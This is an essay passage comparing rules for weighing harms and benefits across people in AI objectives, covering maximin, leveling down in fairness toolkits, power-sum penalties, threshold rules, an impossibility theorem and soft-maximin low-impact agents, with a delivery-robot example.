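Zhong and colleagues' rule deliberately uses low estimates of each group's rewards to allow for limited data. Combined with maximin, this could direct attention to a group because the data on it are thin, even if the model serves it well. They also point to later work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, who showed that people can sometimes gain from misreporting their preferences under rules of this kind. Maximin gives people a reason to misreport, since a group that appears badly served gets the next update.

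In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examined how much everyone else loses when a model serves its worst-off group. They took data on 2,387 people who had chosen between language models' answers, estimated each person's preferences from that person's choices, and calculated how everyone would fare under several rules. They didn't train a language model, and they assumed that 15 features of an answer capture what people care about. They set a person's welfare at zero if the model serves that person no better than picking between two answers at random.

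Both maximizing total welfare and ordinary RLHF left some people with welfare below zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues then set a floor that nobody's welfare could fall below. Average welfare dropped as they raised the floor toward zero, and a small number of people with unusual preferences caused most of the drop.

An invented example shows how a few people can have such a large effect. Suppose a model can adopt a style to any degree t between 0 and 1, and 99 people gain t while one person loses t. If the model maximizes the average gain with no floor on individual outcomes, t is 1 and the average is 0.98. A floor of −0.1 limits t to 0.1 and the average to 0.098. A floor of zero makes t zero, so nobody gains anything. Maximin also chooses zero, because any positive t leaves one person below zero.

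Maximin is a special case of their method, in which the floor is the highest level that everyone can reach. Among the models that meet this floor, the method chooses the one with the highest total welfare. This second step satisfies strong Pareto as long as everyone has a positive weight, so the method would not harm someone above the floor when that benefits no one. It would also have kept the delivery robot out of the lane, since the routes tie on the largest loss and route 1 has the smaller total loss.

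### Classifiers that reach equality by getting worse

Most methods for making models fairer don't use maximin. For classifiers, which sort cases into categories such as high and low risk of cancer, they usually try to close the gap between results for different groups. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that this often leads to leveling down.

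They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. Its designers can move the least certain Black patients from low to high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Once more false alarms would be unacceptable, they can still narrow the gap by moving white patients from high to low risk. With invented figures for the number of cancers found per 100:

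| Version | Black patients | White patients | Gap | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| More Black patients at high risk | 70 | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| Fewer white patients at high risk as well | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

A method that minimizes the gap chooses the last version, which misses 10 more cancers per 100 among white patients than the middle version and finds no more among Black patients. Maximin rates these two versions equally. In this example the last version is also less accurate, so a designer who uses accuracy to break ties would choose the middle one.

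Equalizing methods level down even when they could close the gap entirely by improving the worse-served group. Developers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the equality condition. Changing the model's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these. Changing a few decisions in each group therefore loses less accuracy than changing many in one, so the groups end up at a level between their original ones.

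Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn they enforced three kinds of equality, and each time the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's rate fell. Developers could easily overlook the fall, because fairness reports usually give only the gap between the groups.

These results alone don't prove that the loss was avoidable, since one group's loss might have been necessary for the other's gain. To test this, Mittelstadt and colleagues replaced the equality condition with a minimum rate for every group. On the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, the usual method narrowed the gap in favorable decisions by raising women's rate and lowering men's. With a minimum rate, women's rate rose just as much while the men's rate and accuracy stayed the same, so the men's loss had been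 unnecessary. Raising women's rate to the men's original rate was also possible, but it reduced accuracy more.

They accept that leveling down can sometimes be justified as a means to something else. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the courts had settled whether same-sex couples could marry, with the aim of extending marriage to them. A developer might likewise hold back a model's performance for its largest group of customers to push a company into fixing it for the rest. Both are temporary tactics by people who intend to level up later, whereas an algorithm that minimizes a gap includes no later step that levels up.

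### How much the worse-served group can lose

In deep neural networks, equalizing can hurt the group it is supposed to help. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022), Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues tested seven published fairness methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". The two groups were people labeled male and everyone else. Chris Russell co-wrote both this paper and the one on lung cancer and census records, so the two aren't fully independent.

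All seven methods reduced accuracy for the worse-served group, by 0.1 to 5.1 percentage points. Two of them show how the gap closed. The detection rate is the share of photos with a feature, such as eyeglasses, in which the classifier finds it. All figures are percentages averaged over 13 features, and the gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Detection, better-served group | Detection, worse-served group | Gap | Accuracy, worse-served group |
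|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.88 | 61.34 | 12.54 | 90.14 |
| With a penalty on the gap | 56.11 | 52.34 | 3.77 | 87.86 |
| Ordinary training, second setup | 80.89 | 72.92 | 7.97 | 91.44 |
| FairMixup | 47.85 | 44.27 | 3.58 | 86.36 |

Penalizing the gap cut it by more than two-thirds, but the classifier then missed more features in both groups. FairMixup, a method that trains on blends of images from different groups, more than halved the gap, but the worse-served group's detection rate fell by almost 29 points. Both results are worse than ordinary leveling down because they leave both groups worse off, which violates even weak Pareto. However, one of the seven methods raised detection rates for both groups, by 9 points for the worse-served one, though its accuracy fell slightly for both.

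Zietlow and colleagues trace the problem to how well large networks memorize. A network that labels nearly every training photo correctly has almost no errors in either group, so an equality condition on those photos is already met and can't guide the training. The gap appears only on new photos, where the network generalizes better for one group than for the other. Anything that makes the network worse overall can narrow this gap, and a classifier that guesses at random has no gap.

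They recommend judging a classifier by its accuracy for the worst-served group, as maximin does, and collecting more data for that group. If a designer maximizes only the lowest detection rate, a classifier that reports eyeglasses in every photo gets a perfect score, because false detections don't count against it.

When more photos aren't available, one method generates synthetic ones by blending similar photos that share a label. One version repeatedly checks which group the classifier serves worst and adds synthetic photos for that group. With two groups, accuracy for the worse-served group rose very slightly, from 90.14% to 90.36%, while the other group's hardly changed. The gap in detection rates grew from 12.54 to 14.28 points, so a designer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the method.

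The trade-off is clearer when each of the two groups is split by whether the photo has the feature, making four groups. On the full training set, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.74% to 68.06%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.37% to 85.77%. Untargeted synthetic photos barely changed either figure. The targeting therefore reduced accuracy for the other groups taken together, but this isn't leveling down, because the worst-served group benefited. The other groups also still influenced the training, since the program drew some of its photos from the original collection.

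### From users to bystanders

The results on equalizing methods apply best to penalties on the spread between losses. The classifier results show that rewarding a smaller gap can do serious harm in trained systems, and that developers who track only the gap can miss it. However, part of the harm on CelebA came from memorization, which isn't a problem for a delivery robot comparing two known routes.

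The maximin results apply less well to side-effect penalties. In these experiments, better-served groups lost little under maximin, but the models also had little incentive to harm them. A classifier gains nothing from mislabeling photos of people it already serves well, because its accuracy counts them too. The delivery robot, however, earned its extra 0.1 by delaying B and C, and its task reward didn't count them. Good results for a maximin classifier are therefore weak evidence that a maximin penalty would be safe.

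MaxMin-RLHF also takes the minimum over only two groups and averages within each, so a few members with unusual tastes hardly affect the outcome. A maximin penalty for 1,000 bystanders takes the minimum over 1,000 individuals, any one of whom can determine the choice. The calculations of Wojtowicz and colleagues are closer to this case because they treat each person separately, and they found that a handful of people accounted for most of the cost.

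Unlike a side-effect penalty, maximin applied to benefits rewards a model for doing more, because a model that does nothing useful gives its worst-served users nothing. The penalty is zero when the agent leaves everyone alone, so the agent needs a task reward to act at all. The floor in the example with 100 people works like the penalty, because it measures losses from a baseline. With the floor at zero, the model stays at its baseline, and 99 people go without a benefit to spare one person a loss. The robot that put losses first stayed at the depot for a similar reason.

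## Penalties between the sum and the worst loss

The summed penalty and maximin are two ends of a range. A designer can move between them by raising each loss to a power p before adding:

P = L₁ᵖ + L₂ᵖ + … + Lₙᵖ

If p is 1, this is the summed penalty. If p is 2, a person's first minute of delay adds 1 to the penalty and their tenth adds 19, so the agent gives priority to people who are already losing a lot. Every loss still adds to the penalty, so the delivery robot stays out of the lane. With p at 2, route 1 scores 10² = 100 and route 2 scores 10² + 9² + 9² = 262.

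### The power as an exchange rate

A loss of 10 adds 10ᵖ to the penalty and a loss of 1 adds 1, so 10ᵖ losses of 1 are as bad as one loss of 10.

| p | Losses of 1 that equal one loss of 10 | Losses of 9 that equal one loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.9 |
| 44 | 10⁴⁴ | 103 |

As p grows, the rule approaches maximin. At p = 44, even 100 people losing 9 each no longer outweigh one person losing 10. Much smaller values of p produce the order that the sum, maximin and leximin all failed to produce for the choice between one loss of 10, 100 losses of 9 and 1,000 losses of 1. At p = 4, the three options score 10,000, 656,100 and 1,000, so the 1,000 losses of 1 are best and the 100 losses of 9 are worst. Any p between 3 and about 43 gives the same order.

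Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, discuss α-fairness, the counterpart for levels, which adds up powers of people's levels. If one person is at 20 and another at 10, and α is 2, a small gain for the second makes up for a loss to the first that is (20/10)² = 4 times as large. They object that α has no meaning outside the formula, so it is unclear which value suits a given application. With losses, a designer can at least ask people a concrete question. If they think 500 delays of a minute are as bad as one delay of ten minutes, p is about 2.7. But with that p, 500 delays of an hour are also as bad as one of ten hours, which they may not accept.

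A high p is hard to combine with a task reward. Suppose p is 10, so that one person losing 10 counts for more than everyone alive losing 1 each. If the robot can stay at the depot, it delivers for a reward of 5 only if the penalty weight is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, because A's loss of ten minutes alone adds 10¹⁰ to the penalty before weighting. At that weight, the robot would delay a thousand people by a minute each to gain a millionth of a point of reward. A weight high enough to protect those people would stop the robot from delivering at all.

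Taking the pth root of the total puts the penalty back into minutes, but it brings back part of the old fault, because smaller losses add little when one person's loss is large. If p is 2 and A unavoidably loses 1,000 minutes, the root is 1,000 on route 1 and about 1,000.08 on route 2. With a penalty weight of 1, the difference is less than the extra reward of 0.1, so the robot blocks the lane. Without the root, the losses of B and C add 162 to the penalty however much A loses.

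Repeated choices are also a problem if the agent looks at each case separately. Suppose 100 people in turn face a loss of 10, and the agent can avert each loss by imposing a loss of 1 on each of the other 99. With p = 2, the penalty is 100 for doing nothing and 99 for intervening, so the agent averts every loss and everybody ends up losing 99, as with maximin. Keeping a running total of each person's losses helps here, though it didn't help maximin. If the agent squares these totals, it averts only the first loss. In the second case, intervening would add 295 to the penalty and doing nothing would add 120, because most people have already lost something. At the end, one person has lost nothing and the others have lost 11 each.

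### Weights by rank, thresholds and protected groups

Another compromise is to mix the two penalties:

P = (1 − λ) × (sum of losses) + λ × (largest loss)

This gives the largest loss a weight of 1 and every other loss a weight of 1 − λ. With λ at 0.9, a loss of 10 is as bad as 91 losses of 1. The delivery robot's routes then score 10 and 11.8. Chen and Hooker find it unclear how to choose λ. The generalized Gini rule gives each rank its own weight, which requires choosing more numbers. The weight on a person's loss also depends on who else is losing more, so it can change even when that person's loss stays the same.

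John Hooker and Paul Williams proposed a rule in 2012 whose single parameter is easier to interpret. The threshold Δ is in the same units as the utilities, and everyone within Δ of the worst-off person counts as disadvantaged. For losses, with M as the largest, the rule becomes:

P = min(M, L₁ + Δ) + … + min(M, Lₙ + Δ)

If Δ is 0, the penalty is the sum of the losses. If Δ is at least M, every term equals M and the agent follows maximin. With Δ at 5 minutes, route 1 scores 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 and route 2 scores 30, so the robot stays out of the lane.

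But losses of (10, 6, 6) and (10, 10, 10) also both score 30. Anyone whose loss is within 5 minutes of A's counts as if they had lost as much as A, so the robot can delay them further without increasing its penalty. Chen and Hooker point out this flaw and fix it by replacing maximin with leximin inside the rule. Their version requires solving a series of optimization problems. On realistically sized problems in healthcare budgeting and disaster shelter planning, this took up to 18 seconds for each value of Δ, which is fast enough for a relief agency but too slow for a car about to crash.

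*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) keeps the sum and adds a fixed penalty α if the average harm to some group, identified in advance, exceeds everyone's average by more than β. A group can be a single person. In a population of 1,000, with β at 5 and α at 2,000, one loss of 10 scores 2,010, 100 losses of 9 score 2,900, and 1,000 losses of 1 score 1,000. This is again the order most people seem to want.

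This penalty can lead the delivery robot to delay more people. Suppose A's ten minutes count as harm because the robot could have stayed at the depot. On route 1 the average loss is 3.3, so A's loss is more than 5 above it and the score is 2,010. On route 2 the average rises to 9.3, A's loss is no longer more than 5 above it, and the score is 28. The robot therefore blocks the lane, because delaying B and C raises the average. This is leveling down, as with the penalty on the spread between losses. Comparing each group's average with a fixed figure, instead of with everyone's average, would avoid it.

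### Ignoring losses that are too small to compete

Voorhoeve's proposal to ignore losses that are too small to compete is a form of limited aggregation, which the philosopher Frances Kamm also defends. It fits the usual reactions to the transmitter room and to 100 people losing 9 each.

Suppose a loss counts only if it is at least half as large as the largest loss on the other side, and consider three plans that harm different people:

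| Plan | People harmed | Loss to each |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 10 |
| Y | 100 | 6 |
| Z | 10,000 | 4 |

X is better than Y because Y's 100 losses of 6 count against X's loss of 10 and together outweigh it. Y is better than Z because Z's losses of 4 count against Y's losses of 6 and outweigh them. But Z is better than X, because Z's losses of 4 don't count against X's loss of 10. An agent that compares these plans in pairs therefore has no best plan.

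The agent also needs to compare how much more each person would lose under one plan than under the other. If it compared each person's total loss instead, the ten minutes A loses on every route would make a four-minute delay to B and C irrelevant.

### Five conditions that conflict

These costs are not just signs of clumsy formulas. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, prove that no ranking of outcomes satisfies five modest conditions:

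- **Weak Pareto:** an outcome is better if it is better for everyone.
- **Replication invariance:** if we copy every person the same number of times, the ranking of two outcomes stays the same.
- **Acyclicity:** a chain of outcomes, each better than the last, never leads back to its start.
- **Minimal priority:** for any gain to one of the worst-off people, there is a loss so small that the gain is worth it even if all the best-off people bear that loss, however many they are.
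- **Minimal aggregation:** a small enough loss to any one person is worth it if everyone else gains enough.

Their example has 500 people. 100 are at level 0 and 400 are at 200. Suppose the priority condition lets us raise one person at the bottom by 3 if each of the 400 gives up 1. We do this once for each person at the bottom:

| | 100 worst-off people | 400 best-off people |
|---|---|---|
| Start | All at 0 | All at 200 |
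| After 1 step | One at 3, the rest at 0 | All at 199 |
| After 100 steps | All at 3 | All at 100 |

Every step is an improvement. Now suppose there are only five people, and the aggregation condition makes (0, 200, 200, 200, 200) better than (3, 100, 100, 100, 100), since one person gives up 3 and four people gain 100. Copying everyone in both outcomes 100 times gives the start and the end of the table. By replication invariance, the start is better than the end, so a hundred improvements have led to a worse outcome, which acyclicity forbids.

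This example doesn't need weak Pareto. Fleurbaey and colleagues show that the conflict remains without it, even if the priority condition applies only between very poor and very rich people and the aggregation condition applies only to large populations. Asking which choices are permissible, rather than which outcomes are better, doesn't remove the conflict.

The result is about levels, but we can restate it for losses by giving everyone a baseline of 200. The 100 people start with losses of 200 and the 400 with none. Each step cuts one person's loss from 200 to 197 and raises the loss of each of 400 others by 1. The "best-off" are now the people who lose least, so the 400 could be poor.

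The proof assumes that people can always gain more, but a loss can't fall below zero. If everyone but the worst-off person has lost less than a minute, even recovering all of it may not justify adding to that person's loss. The aggregation condition is therefore plausible for losses only when the others have enough to recover, as they do in the example, where the 400 recover 100 each.

Each of the rules gives up at least one condition:

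| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Summed penalty and power sums | Priority |
| Hooker–Williams rule | Priority |
| Leximin | Aggregation |
| Maximin | Aggregation, and priority if several people tie for worst-off |
| Geometric Gini rule | Replication invariance |
| Limited aggregation in pairs | Acyclicity |

A penalty is a number, so ranking outcomes by it can't produce a cycle, and a designer is unlikely to give up weak Pareto. The remaining conditions a designer could give up are priority, aggregation and replication invariance.

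The geometric Gini rule violates replication invariance, so duplicating everyone can reverse its ranking of two outcomes. It gives the best-off person's level a weight of 1, the next 2, then 4, and so on, so the worst-off person's weight is larger than all the others combined. With two people, (3, 10) scores 2 × 3 + 10 = 16 and beats (5, 5), which scores 2 × 5 + 5 = 15. If we duplicate everyone, (5, 5, 5, 5) scores 75 and beats (3, 3, 10, 10), which scores 8 × 3 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 10 + 10 = 66. The ranking reverses because duplication raises the worse-off half's share of the total weight from two-thirds to four-fifths.

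With a baseline of 10, the same rule's ranking of losses of (5, 5) and (7, 0) reverses in the same way. A designer who tested an agent with two bystanders would therefore see it choose one plan, but might find that it chooses the other in a building with four.

Fleurbaey and colleagues find replication invariance compelling and look for other solutions. One, which they reject, is to drop acyclicity, as Scanlon and Thomas Nagel's pairwise comparison of complaints does. Suppose a complaint is the difference between the square roots of a person's levels under two options. Then (1, 1, 15) is better than (1, 0, 17), which is better than (0, 0, 25), which is better than (1, 1, 15). The option with the strongest complaint against it loses each comparison, and the three verdicts form a cycle.

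Measuring each complaint against the best that a person could get under any available option removes the circle. This is close to the regret penalty for the delivery robot and has the same drawback, which is that adding or removing an option can change the verdict on the others. Fleurbaey and colleagues disagree about whether a permissible choice must remain permissible when other options are removed. Two of them think it must, and the third does not. The robot that went back to blocking the lane once a third route appeared is some evidence for the majority, though the fault there was partly in which options the designer counted.

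Another solution weakens the aggregation condition by adding a threshold. An agent could first minimize the total by which losses exceed, say, 5 minutes, and consider all the losses only to break ties. One 10-minute loss exceeds the threshold by 5 minutes, 100 losses of 9 minutes exceed it by a total of 400, and 1,000 losses of 1 minute don't exceed it, so the agent ranks the three options as most people would. But it would also let a million people lose 5 minutes each to cut one person's loss from 6 minutes to 5.9.

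For most agents, I would give up the priority condition and use a power sum. The condition requires a large loss to outweigh any number of tiny ones, but an agent that affects at most a thousand people needs much less. With p slightly above 3, a thousand losses of 1 can't outweigh a loss of 10.

 

### Agents that soften maximin

AI researchers have mostly applied such compromises to an agent's objectives, such as finishing a task and avoiding damage, rather than to people. In *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) give the agent a second reward that falls when it disturbs its surroundings and recovers when it undoes the disturbance. In one version, the agent first keeps this safety reward above a threshold and only then pursues its task. They found that noise in the agent's estimates interferes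 with such rules. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) return to the problem of overestimated values in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, replace the threshold with a smooth curve. Their main rule, SFELLA, transforms each objective's value x and adds up the results:

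ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e⁻ˣ otherwise

A loss of L therefore counts as eᴸ − 1, so one loss of 10 equals about 12,800 losses of 1. This ratio depends on the units, unlike in a power sum. If a change of units doubled every number, one loss of 20 would equal about 76 million losses of 2.

Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with the threshold agent on four small boards from the earlier work, training each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeating every condition 100 times. On one board, the agent carries bottles along a corridor and can drop and break them. The threshold agent sometimes stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. While it was still exploring at random, every way of finishing the task looked too risky. SFELLA always gave the task some weight and kept learning.

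SFELLA and the threshold agent did equally well on three of the four boards by the end of training. The threshold agent did better overall on the fourth, a box-pushing puzzle. When the team rescaled the safety reward, SFELLA beat the threshold agent in 5 of 16 variants and lost in 2, which gives it a modest advantage in learning speed.

Smith and colleagues also tried a rule, SEBA, that squares the safety losses and leaves the task reward unchanged, which is a power sum with p = 2. It did worse than simple addition, but the test was unfair because the boards give a positive safety reward for undoing damage, and squaring turns that reward into another penalty. They suggest that each objective could represent one person's preferences, but the boards have no bystanders, so how these rules would divide harm between people is still untested.

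Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do aggregate over people. Their robot has no task reward. It tries to increase human power, which they measure by roughly how many goals each person could attain. A goal that someone can reach only half the time counts for a quarter of a certain one in their preferred version. If X is a person's total, the robot's reward at each moment is

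−(X₁^−ξ + X₂^−ξ + … + Xₙ^−ξ)^η

They recommend a ξ of at least 1 to protect a person's "last" bit of power, meaning the choice between two goals. With ξ at 1, a person who falls from two attainable goals to one adds 0.5 to the sum in brackets. Raising somebody else from two goals to any larger number subtracts less than 0.5, so that gain alone cannot make up for the loss. Gains to several people can make up for it, since three people who go from two goals to four together subtract 0.75. The rule therefore violates the priority condition, as any other power sum does. The exponent η, which is above 1, makes the robot reluctant to accept a bad moment in exchange for a good one later.

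Because the formula depends on levels, the robot also has a reason to redistribute. If one person has one attainable goal and another has 100, the sum is 1.01. If the robot removes 50 of the second person's goals to give the first person one more, the sum falls to 0.52, so the robot would do it. A side-effect penalty would count the same act as a loss of 50 goals.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much the same formula from explicit conditions, including the Pigou–Dalton principle. Another condition is that some losses of power are so large that no gain to one equally powerful person can make up for them. A third is that adding an all-powerful person to the population changes nothing. The paper is theoretical and leaves empirical validation to a companion paper.
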